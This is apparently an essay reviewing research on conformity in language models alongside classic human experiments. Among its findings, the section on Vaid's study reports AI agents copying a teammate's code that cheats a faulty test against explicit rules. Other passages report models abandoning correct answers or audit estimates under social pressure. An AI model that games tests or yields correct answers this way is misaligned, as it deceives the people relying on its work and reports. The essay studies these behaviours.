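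A worked solution is evidence, but it is also text containing an answer, so either could explain why it protects the model's correct answers. The results with a false argument slightly favour the evidence explanation. The model gave up 40.2% of its correct answers when nothing came before the argument, 30.9% when only its earlier answer did, and 20.5% when its reasoning was included too. Adding the reasoning helped even though the stated answer was the same, but it also made the text longer. Hu and Qu kept the model's first answer in the conversation but had never asked for reasoning, so the conversation contained less support for that answer.

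### Larger models

Hu and Qu didn't test any frontier models, and their results don't show how those models would behave. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the no-source loss rose with size, from 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91.8% at 7 billion. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found the opposite trend over a wider range of model sizes. Garcia gave models correct working for school maths problems, followed by a final line with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for Qwen2.5 32B. Larger models may therefore copy much less, at least when they can check the answer against the working.

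Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told four larger or newer models that a source had chosen a particular option, which was actually wrong, and that the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Varying the stated accuracy helps to distinguish copying an answer from treating it as evidence. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer for that option.

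| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude switched to the suggested answer much more often when it came from the most reliable source, as they should if they treat that source's answer as evidence. Qwen switched about equally often whatever the source's record, which fits copying or a fixed habit of agreeing. GPT-5.4 rarely switched, and some of its switches may have been ordinary instability. This can't be ruled out because Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often models moved to the same option when nobody had suggested it. Every suggestion in their test had a source, so the results don't show how often these models would follow one without a source.

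## Being watched, evaluated and kept in the group

The direct test for normative conformity keeps the others' information the same and changes only the social consequences of disagreeing with them. A researcher might say that everyone will see the answer, that it will count in a performance review, or that the same people will go on working together afterwards. None of this makes the others more likely to be right, so it shouldn't affect a person or a model that uses their answers only as evidence.

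The condition for following the group is S > (p − q)V, where S is the social penalty for disagreeing, p is the chance that one's own answer is right, q is the chance that the group's answer is right, and V is the value of being right. The direct test changes only S, whereas a harder question lowers p and better-informed peers raise q.

A researcher learns more when a model's answers differ between a secret ballot and a named one than when they stay the same. Training may have given the model a habit of agreeing that is equally strong whether or not anyone is watching. That habit would also be normative conformity, but it would produce the same votes in both ballots.

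### Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students

Deutsch and Gerard ran this test on people in the 1955 paper that distinguished the two kinds of influence. Their participants, 101 psychology students at New York University, judged lines as in Asch's experiment, but with three confederates. Each student went through the 18 rounds twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. The confederates were wrong on 12 rounds each time, so a student could make at most 24 errors by following them.

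In the face-to-face condition, the students sat with the confederates and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous condition, four students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that they were Subject No. 3 and that the bulbs on their panel showed the answers of the other three, but an accomplice controlled the bulbs. These students' position was close to that of a language model reading a claimed consensus, because they saw only signals attributed to people who had not given those answers.

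A third condition kept the partitions and added a prize. The experimenters told the students that their group was one of twenty, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Any member's wrong answer counted against the group.

Other students wrote down their own judgment before they saw anyone else's. Some wrote on unsigned paper that they later threw away, some signed sheets that they knew the experimenter would collect, and some used a Magic Pad, a writing tablet that erases when the user lifts its plastic cover. The table shows the average number of errors, out of 24, in which students followed the others.

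| Condition | Wrote nothing | Magic Pad | Unsigned paper | Signed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | not tested | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Anonymity lowered errors from about 30% of the possible total to 25%. Deutsch and Gerard report this difference as significant at the .001 level, which is surprising with 13 students in each condition. To reach that level, the standard deviation within each condition would have to be less than one error, whereas Asch's participants had ranged from no errors to twelve. Normative influence predicts a drop in errors under anonymity, but the evidence for it here is probably weaker than the reported significance suggests.

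The group prize had a much larger effect, more than doubling the number of errors. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the anonymous condition without a prize did. Yet repeating the others' wrong answers harmed the group, since each error reduced its chance of winning. A prize for accuracy could make the others' answers look more careful, and so better evidence, but it also gives each student more reason to trust a clear view of the lines. When Franzen and Mader paid people for their own accuracy on a similar task, errors fell.

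Even when students answered anonymously with the lines in plain view, they followed the others into an average of 2.77 errors out of 12, or 23%. Asch's participants had been wrong less than 1% of the time when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that even someone under no normative influence may treat other people's judgments as "a more or less trustworthy source of information". They added that informational influence could explain most of the results of earlier experiments, with normative influence playing an incidental part. This is nearly the opposite of the common textbook account of Asch.

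The remaining errors don't reflect informational influence alone, though. Deutsch and Gerard found from questionnaires that many students hadn't realised their answers were anonymous, so for them the partitions only hid the others' facial reactions. The experiment also had no solo condition and relied on Asch's, which did not include judgments from memory.

Writing down an answer first reduced errors far more than anonymity did. Deutsch and Gerard saw this as normative influence in the opposite direction, with students trying to live up to their own stated judgment. They suspected that students who wrote on unsigned paper still thought others could see their answers, which would explain why the Magic Pad helped less. But they also noted that a written record stops people from misremembering what they first saw. Ni's experiment on a language model supports this simpler explanation, because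 a worked solution protected correct answers whether or not the prompt presented it as the model's own.

### Six models vote on a fruit

In the fruit vote, a model assigned a preference for one of two fruits learns that others in the meeting want the second fruit. To test for normative conformity, Bito and colleagues changed who would see the vote, whether it would affect the model's performance review, and whether the model would keep working with the others. In another comparison, they changed what the others knew about the room. They also ran each version with the fruits swapped, so that a general preference for bananas wouldn't be mistaken for conformity.

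| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| A named ballot instead of a secret one | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 70B |
| The vote counts in a performance review, instead of not counting | All except Llama 3.1 8B |
| The others are regular colleagues, instead of temporary ones | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 |
| The others have seen the room, instead of not having seen it | All except Llama 3.1 8B |

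The review and colleague comparisons both used a named ballot. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time when the ballot was named, so its conformity could not increase when colleagues would stay on. Naming the ballot barely changed GPT-5.1's conformity, but the model conformed much more when the vote would affect its review. In a test that varied only whether the ballot was named, GPT-5.1 would have appeared to show no normative conformity.

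Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the conditions, which Bito and colleagues attribute to a generally low tendency to conform. But the same model usually conformed to six numbered people in Hu and Qu's experiment. A likelier reason is that the fruit prompt explicitly states which fruit the model prefers, and a small model may treat that line as an instruction. If so, its result is weak evidence of how it handles disagreement over an answer it worked out itself.

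Bito and colleagues also gave the models a history in which participants had repeatedly backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more often on the fruit. This could be deference to a popular colleague, but a record of successful proposals is also some evidence of good judgment. Shirt colour is not evidence of good judgment, yet three models were more likely to follow a new speaker who wore the same colour as the popular one. This result is weak because one model was less likely to do so and two never followed the new speaker at all.

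### Does the named ballot isolate approval?

Consideration for others can't explain why a model votes for the banana more often when people can see its vote, because the other people in the room want the banana just as much in a secret ballot. It can explain why the model votes for the banana at all. The choice of fruit has no correct answer, so a considerate voter might reasonably choose what the others like, and doing so would be neither an error nor a bid for approval.

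This reply is weaker for the comparison between regular and temporary colleagues. Regular members of the team will presumably see more of the fruit than people who leave after the meeting, so their preference arguably deserves more weight. The prompt changes a legitimate reason to agree along with the social consequences of disagreeing. The named ballot is the cleaner comparison, even though the performance review affected more models.

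Models may also pick up what the experimenter expects. A sentence stressing that everyone will see the vote has no obvious purpose except to suggest that being seen should matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, showed the studies' instructions to six frontier models and asked them to infer each study's purpose. The models inferred it correctly in 65.2% of cases. Only 15.6% of the studies of conformity and peer influence hid their purpose from more than half of the models.

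Knowing the purpose of a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three open-weight models a text version of Asch's line task. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the same model followed the majority 83.3% of the time. In some of those replies, it stated the right answer before overriding it. The other two models, both Llama, followed the majority less than 1% of the time with either prompt.

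Bose's result also partly answers the objection. The line task is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, yet no model conformed when the prompt left out its name, so a familiar setup was not enough to produce conformity. Bito and colleagues' prompts don't name an experiment, and the secret-ballot version looks about as artificial as the named one. A better control would keep the named ballot but show the vote only to people who prefer the apple. If the audience's disapproval matters, the model should vote for the apple more often. If any mention of an audience suggests that the experimenter wants conformity, the model should still move toward the banana.

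Models also do not act on every social pressure that a prompt describes. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports a pilot in which four models voted on a harmful proposal in a simulated community. The prompts used six types of message, such as threats to the voter or the group, rewards for silence, and promises of protection for speaking out. None clearly changed how the models voted, but with only 96 ballots for each type, the pilot could have missed a moderate effect. The messages also concerned what voters said about the proposal rather than how they voted.

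The fruit vote provides less evidence than its 120 runs per condition suggest. Bito and colleagues set GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 to temperature 0, which removes chance from a model's choice of words, apart from small technical variations. Each condition used two prompts, one for each arrangement of the fruits, so a perfectly repeatable model could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Its 120 runs would amount to two separate observations, fewer than the 13 that Deutsch and Gerard got from 13 students. The Llama models ran at temperature 0.1, which adds little variety.

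Because the models' answers are repeatable, the design makes it easy to see the effect of changing a sentence, but it is unclear whether the same effect would appear with a different choice or different wording. Several models responded to three kinds of social cost, which makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced all the results, but they all voted on one main scenario. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* instead sampled answers at temperature 1 across ten sentences, and calculated margins of error from the variation between models and sentences rather than counting every reply as independent.

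Prompt wording can greatly affect results. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had models share ten points between a member of their own arbitrarily named group and a member of another. After ten rounds of play, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 3.77 points more than it did without that history. This increase disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

Chen's experiments also raise a doubt about votes with little at stake. When the models could only give points away, a group label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism. When they could also keep points for themselves, the figure fell to about 2. Favouritism isn't conformity, but the fruit vote also has low stakes, because the model gives up only a preference that the prompt assigned to it. The effect of a named ballot might be much smaller if following the others meant giving a wrong answer.

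### When a career is at stake

The prospect of a reward can make models yield less to pressure in an audit, where the documents support a particular answer. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models estimate figures such as a company's warranty reserve on behalf of a human auditor. The auditor's superior or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence.

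In some messages, the superior added that a promotion round was coming up and the auditor would have a good chance after doing well on this job, or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. Other messages had a neutral sentence of similar length, such as where the next team meeting would be. The models moved their estimate in the requested direction in 194 of 1,484 trials with a neutral sentence and in 52 of 1,484 with a career hint. Two open-weight models account for most of this drop. When the superior made the request, the hint cut yielding from 96% to 38% in Gemma 4 31B and from 42% to 1% in Qwen3.8 27B.

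Many models referred the matter to someone more senior instead of yielding. They did so in 611 of 742 trials when the finance chief hinted at a job, compared with 40 of 742 when the finance chief added the neutral sentence. Professional rules treat such an offer as a threat to the auditor's independence, and the models may have learned those rules.

These results suggest that personal consequences don't always push a model toward agreement. Their effect may depend on what the model considers good conduct. In a vote on a fruit, a good colleague might go along with the others, but a good auditor shouldn't change a figure for a promotion. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Wang's models faced one challenger instead of several people who agreed, and the hint came from the person making the request, so it was more like a bribe than a routine review.

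In some of the audit models, Wang's neutral sentences were enough to reduce yielding, even though they were irrelevant. The fruit vote had no such neutral condition, because Bito and colleagues compared only opposite statements, such as that the vote would or would not affect a review. A difference could therefore mean that the prospect of a review raised conformity, or that the assurance of no review lowered it. Either would show that the model responds to social consequences, but only the first would show that evaluation makes it conform more than it otherwise would.

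### Copying a teammate's cheat

If models follow others for approval, they should stop when the others' behaviour is met with disapproval. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this on AI agents that could copy a teammate's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. Agents on a team could also open a file of teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

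Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. On teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating get accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as most agents still copied it when the file labelled it rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

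Approval made some difference, since agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, whereas 4 of 68 agents on teams cheated when given an empty file and no such sentence. But that sentence describes how the grading works, not a teammate's approval. When the cheating teammate endorsed the cheat in a team chat, the message had no effect: 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it.

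Vaid's other explanation is that the file shows agents how to pass the faulty test. Every honest solution fails it, but the teammate's code passes. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and crediting the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise it further. Hu and Qu similarly found that an unattributed answer can sway a model as much as one attributed to people. The source did matter in another experiment, though, where all 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat but only 72 of 84 copied the same code when the prompt presented it as their own earlier attempt.

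A warning from an honest teammate was more effective than rejection. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that pointed out the faulty test and the rule against cheating cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning if the file labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled. The warning both expressed disapproval and explained why the test was failing, so it is unclear which the agents responded to. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

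These experiments test whether agents copy conduct rather than factual answers. An agent that copies a cheat is breaking a rule in its instructions, and it can run the tests itself to check that the code passes. A model that switches its answer from Jupiter to Saturn has only the others' word to rely on. Copying that persists after rejection is therefore evidence that agents can follow one another without approval, but it doesn't show how much approval contributes when a model changes a factual answer.

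## Expertise and group membership of the others

Another way to separate informational from normative conformity is to keep the others' answer the same and change who they are. Suppose nine people in a prompt answer "yes" to a question. If they are experts in the subject, each answer has a higher likelihood ratio, so a model that uses the answers as evidence should follow them more often. If they are instead members of Group Blue, about which nothing else is known, the ratio stays the same. A model that changes its answer because of the group's name seems to be responding to membership rather than evidence.

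This only works if the colour doesn't affect how reliable the others seem. People often think members of their own group are better judges, and one school of social psychology holds that this is how group influence normally works.

### The challenge from self-categorization theory

According to *self-categorization theory*, which the psychologist John Turner developed in the 1980s, people think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group depending on the situation. Spears (2021) applies this to conformity in *Social Influence and Group Identity*. People expect to agree with those they regard as similar to themselves, so disagreement from such people gives them reason to doubt their own judgment. They may then come to believe the group's answer privately. Turner called this *referent informational influence*.

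Deutsch and Gerard's scheme has no obvious place for the effect of group membership on how people judge evidence. They treated a group's influence as a matter of approval, and evidence as unrelated to membership. In Turner's account, membership helps determine whose answers count as good evidence. Asch's participants, for example, were shaken because the other men presumably had eyes like their own. Turner accepted that people also conform for approval, but denied that this is the only way a group influences its members.

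Spears describes an experiment in which a British man and woman discussed various topics with a Dutch man and woman. Their views diverged by nationality on the claim that British food is bad, and by gender on the claim that television should show more sport. The participants moved toward a group's view only when the topic was relevant to that group. Consulting the people most likely to share their perspective would produce this pattern, but so could loyalty.

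People can trust members of their own group more even when the group is arbitrary. In *Peer influence* (Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey, 2013), 24 people took a sham test with optical illusions and were told that they were "foreground perceivers". They then estimated the number of dots on a screen after seeing an earlier participant's estimate. Their answers matched that estimate slightly more often when it came from another foreground perceiver (67.8%) than when it came from someone else (65.4%). On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in their own group at 4.9 and in the other groups at 4.1.

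### Psychologists and historians

*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell, Turner and colleagues, 1990) added group membership to Asch's line task. According to InThinking's summary for students, *Abrams et al (1990)*, fifty psychology students each took part with three confederates. The experimenter introduced the confederates as students of either psychology or ancient history, neither of which helps anyone judge a line. The confederates agreed on a wrong answer in nine of the 18 rounds. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately on a score sheet, supposedly because the experimenter was busy with the computer.

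| Confederates | Conformity when answering aloud | Conformity when writing privately |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (in-group) | 58% | 33% |
| Ancient history students (out-group) | 8% | 26% |

Across all four conditions, participants conformed in 138 of 432 cases, or 32%. This figure is an average over participants who all knew which department the confederates came from, though *LLMs Trust Their Own* treats it as a baseline without group labels. The experiment had no unlabelled majority for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 50-point gap in public came from following the psychologists more and how much from following the historians less.

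In private, the gap shrank to 7 points, which was not statistically significant. It should have remained if participants had simply trusted other psychologists' eyesight more. Abrams and colleagues conclude that being watched creates normative pressure only when the in-group is watching. Participants followed the historians more in private than in public, apparently because some avoided agreeing with outsiders when others could hear.

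Turner's theory also gets some support, because participants reported more uncertainty when the in-group disagreed with them. The private condition may also have hidden some informational influence. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, repeat a concern raised by Abrams and colleagues that someone who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and so resist the group. With about 12 people in each condition, the experiment gives strong evidence of a gap in public but little evidence about whether a smaller gap remained in private.

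### Returning influence to a human partner

Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, separated informational from normative influence by varying a partner's earlier behaviour. Their 60 participants watched a series of dots, marked where the first one appeared and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate of the same position. On every second trial they could revise their own estimate, and on the others they watched the partner revise.

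Each participant had four partners, supposedly two people and two computers. One partner of each kind shifted its estimates far toward the participant's, while the other hardly shifted. A program simulated all four and made them equally accurate. Participants therefore couldn't predict how good a partner's next estimate would be from how far it had shifted, but they could feel obligated to a partner that had shifted toward them.

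Participants moved further toward their partner when they were less confident, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. They also moved further toward a person who had just moved toward them, especially when their own confidence was low. With computers, the partner's earlier movement had no detectable effect. Participants rated the yielding and stubborn human partners as about equally accurate, and rated their own performance below the stubborn partner's. If they had cared only about accuracy, they should have followed the stubborn partner at least as much as the yielding one, but they followed the stubborn partner less.

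Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier research had linked to changes of mind, varied with confidence for both kinds of partner. With human partners only, this relationship also depended on how far the partner had moved. Activity in two regions associated with thinking about other people's minds varied with how far a human partner had moved, and one of them, the temporoparietal junction, became more closely coupled with the cingulate region when both influences favoured a revision. A whole-brain search found signals related to confidence but none related to the partner's movement, so the behavioural result is stronger than the brain-imaging result.

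Other experiments support this. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, participants followed the same partner more during periods when that partner was following them. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* found no such increase when the partner was a computer or a robot. One influence can therefore change without the other in the same person. These experiments do not answer Turner's challenge, however, because reciprocating one partner's influence is different from belonging to a group, and participants had no reason to think that one human partner was more like them than the other.

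### Blue and green majorities

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani gave 12 open-weight language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a version of Abrams and colleagues' experiment. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and Asch's line comparisons, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Each model saw seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone, then had to reply with only a letter.

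One added sentence stated the model's group, and a label after each participant's name gave that participant's group. The two groups were either Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

| Groups | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
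| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Comparing the two columns is most useful because their prompts differ only in the participants' label. The unlabelled prompt lacks the sentence about membership, so a difference from its rate of 13.3% could partly reflect the extra text. The gap between the columns is largest for colours, at 12.2 percentage points. Swapping Blue and Green changed the rates by less than a percentage point, so the models weren't just responding to a particular colour.

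The models followed GPT much less than they followed models from their own family. This gap is hard to justify by accuracy, because GPT models are probably more accurate than the family of a small open-weight model. The gap between AI assistants and humans is easier to justify this way, since an AI assistant may well be better at science questions than an unnamed study participant.

The models followed every other out-group significantly less than they followed unlabelled participants, but for human majorities the difference was not significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may have already assumed the unlabelled participants were human. If the second explanation is right, the 13.3% and 11.8% figures measure nearly the same thing.

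### An ally from the other group

The researchers then had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. They also repeated the experiment with models that reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows average conformity across the three kinds of group.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's group, letter only | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
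| Other group, letter only | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Model's group, with reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model *more* likely to choose the wrong one. This is odd because the outsider supports the right answer and takes a vote away from the wrong one. The models may have treated an outsider's support as a sign that an answer was wrong, or seeing both group labels in one list may have made the groups more conspicuous. Self-categorization theory predicts that people's group identities also tend to matter more when another group is there for comparison.

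Without labels, one ally did not change conformity on average. The four largest models conformed slightly less and five of the smaller ones conformed more. Hussain and Nielbo found a much clearer benefit, but their ally was one of four assistants, while the ally here faced six opponents.

When the majority had no group label, step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed the outsider's unexpected effect. Soffer and colleagues say that reasoning "neutralizes" favouritism, because neither group's majority then differed significantly from an unlabelled one. But when the two groups are compared directly, some favouritism remained. Models that reasoned followed their own group 2.4 points more often than the other group, a statistically significant difference, compared with 9.1 points without reasoning. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because there was less conformity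 for a label to change.

In another test, participants had safety credentials, such as having passed a safety audit, and the model either had the same credential or did not. These figures are for cases where the other participants all gave the same wrong answer and the model answered with only a letter.

| What the prompt says about the model | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
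|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Models without the credential followed credentialed outsiders more than they followed their own group, so apparent trustworthiness mattered more than membership. Passing a safety audit is weak evidence that someone can answer a science question, but a model might take it as a general sign of quality.

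Membership still had an effect of its own. Conformity to an uncredentialed majority was 2.9% when a model was told that it had the credential and 11.8% when it was told that it did not. Being told that it lacked the credential also made the model follow a credentialed majority less. A loss of confidence in its own answer would not alone explain this, since it should have made the model follow both majorities more.

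### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) directly compared human experts with other models. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions about short texts, general knowledge and ethics. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time.

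When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave it too 36.5% of the time on the reading questions, compared with 16.0% when nine language models had given it. The rates were 39.0% and 15.5% for general knowledge, and 63.9% and 38.7% for ethics. Friends had about the same influence as language models. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they are not conformity rates in the sense used here. On the reading questions, the models made errors 10% to 12% of the time when nobody else had answered, so wrong answers from other language models added only a few percentage points.

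Bajaj and Tiganj stress that the answers carried no information on average, since they were right only half the time. But each model received every question separately, with no feedback on which answers had been right, so it could not detect this and could rely only on what experts are usually like.

Judged by Bayes' rule, the size of the shift is quite reasonable. For Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions, nine mistaken experts moved the log-odds toward their answer by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. If the nine made independent errors, dividing each shift by nine and converting back to probabilities gives the accuracy that would justify it, which is 71% for each expert, 60% for each language model and 56% for each friend. These accuracies are plausible, though nine experts would rarely be fully independent.

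The expert effect is good evidence that models take account of apparent reliability. Hu and Qu's panel of professors likewise swayed models more than people identified by number did. But a model might instead have learned to defer to the word "expert", whatever the person's field. Attributing the answers to experts in an unrelated subject would help distinguish these two explanations.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The tested models seldom changed their initial answer, but when they did, they sided with an expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. They sided with a friend in only 28% to 40%, so they usually chose the other language model's answer over the friend's. In the prompt that Bajaj and Tiganj print, the language model's answer comes last, which may have made the tested models more likely to choose it.

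This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that models follow AI peers more than humans, but the two studies used different kinds of humans. An unnamed study participant is more like a friend than an expert. Together, the results suggest that models give the most weight to human experts and less to other AI systems, with ordinary people weighted about the same as AI systems or somewhat less. A model could arrive at that order just by estimating who is likely to be right. When Zhong and colleagues' prompts stated the same accuracy for human and AI advisers, models weighted them equally. But those models reasoned step by step, which may have weakened any preference for one over the other.

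### Pressure, misplaced trust or imitation

The effect of colour labels is harder to explain as an estimate of accuracy, since nothing about Group Green suggests that its members are bad at science. Social pressure is not an obvious explanation either. The prompts mention no one who will see the model's answer or react to it, and Soffer and colleagues point out that a general wish to please would not explain why a model agrees less with Group Green than with unlabelled participants. People may have a social reason to disagree with another group, since the students in Abrams and colleagues' study seem to have avoided siding with historians when others could hear. Testing the colour labels with both secret and named ballots would show whether the same is true of models.

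The models may instead have assumed that their own group was more reliable, as people do in Turner's theory. This would be informational conformity based on a bad estimate. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt that both groups had answered 70% of earlier questions correctly. If the gap between Blue and Green disappeared, misplaced trust would be the likely cause. If it remained, the conformity would be normative in the sense used here.

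Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source of this habit is human writing, in which people regularly trust insiders and doubt outsiders. They cite earlier work that found hostility to out-groups even in models trained only to predict text. This source would explain where the habit came from, but not whether it is informational or normative. Some people in those texts believe their own side knows better, while others support their side even when they know it is wrong, and a model could have learned either behavior.

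Models may also recognise the experiment. Psychologists have used arbitrary groups to study favouritism since the 1970s, and a prompt that assigns the model to Group Blue and lists seven members of Group Green closely resembles those studies. That might be why a meaningless colour had a larger effect than the difference between AI and human participants. Recognition can have a large effect, as it did for the model in Bose's test that conformed only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. A less familiar label, such as whether a participant's number is odd or even, would be just as arbitrary and much less likely to be recognised.

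## What models say in public and in private

If someone votes with the group in public but against it in private, the public vote was probably compliance. Researchers apply the same reasoning to language models. Bito and colleagues, for example, expect normative influence to appear mainly when others are observing, and informational influence to lead to private acceptance. On this view, a model that gives the majority's answer in a discussion but returns to its own in private was only complying.

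Experiments with secret and named ballots compare votes from separate runs. Other experiments record a public and a private answer from the same agent, and their results seem to conflict. In some, agents publicly went along with positions they opposed in private, whereas in another they privately gave a false answer that they seldom endorsed in public.

### What makes an answer private

The argument assumes that the public and private answers differ only in who can see them. An experimenter can arrange this for a person by sending everyone else out of the room. For a model, the experimenter can only change the prompt, either by promising confidentiality or by not mentioning an audience.

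The model may not treat a promise of privacy as true. Somebody will read the answer, since there would otherwise be no reason to ask for it, and most of Asch's participants who wrote their answers down still expected the experimenter to compare them with the group's. Kelman argued that compliance depends on whether the influencer can observe the behaviour, directly or indirectly. If a model answers as though the group might see its reply, its compliance will look like acceptance.

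The wording can also cause the opposite mistake. Asking a model what it *truly* thinks suggests that its public answer was different, so the model may give a dissenting view because the question seems to call for one.

Researchers must also decide how much of the conversation to show the model when they question it in private. If they leave the conversation out, they remove the others' evidence as well as the audience, so they learn little if the model returns to its initial answer. If they keep it in, the model may still agree with the others because it finds them convincing, is copying a repeated answer, or is staying consistent with its own earlier messages.

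A model asked in private may still be answering as a member of the group. In Kelman's experiment, students expressed an attractive speaker's opinions only while they were thinking of him. That test is hard to repeat with a model because deleting the group from the prompt usually deletes what the group said too.

If a model is given the same conversation when it answers in public and in private, a difference between the two answers suggests that the audience matters. A match is less informative because almost any explanation could account for it.

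### Twenty agents discuss a policy

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of models show *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers.

In that scenario, the prompt told 16 agents that they privately thought the plan too fast and too expensive. It also told them that the neighbours who spoke up all sounded enthusiastic, and gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts while fitting in. The other four agents had instructions to voice genuine support. Before the discussion, YS asked each agent what it truly thought and promised that nobody else could see the reply.

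YS counted dissenters as conforming if their public statements were neutral or supportive. Across the eight models, the share of dissenters who conformed in the discussion ranged from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7.

The authority behind the policy had no clear effect. Conformity averaged 88% when a few people had merely mentioned the policy, and it did not rise steadily as the backing grew to a top-down mandate. The effect was significant when all the runs were pooled, but not for six of the eight models when each was tested separately. Agents weighing the consequences of dissent should have been more cautious about contradicting a chief executive than a casual remark.

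The prompt, however, gave the agents both their private beliefs and their wish to fit in. A model that writes cautious lines for a character described as a quiet dissenter may just be playing the part. YS tested this by removing the sentence about apparent support and replacing the goal of fitting in with a neutral one. Average conformity fell from 85% to 72%, and YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction rather than the instructions. For Llama 3.3 70B, though, the rate fell from 92% to 52%, the lowest of any model, so the two changes had a large effect on that model.

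The shorter prompt still assigned the opinion under the heading "Your private belief", which a model could take as a hint to keep it private. YS also did not test how often the dissenters would make neutral remarks if nobody supported the policy.

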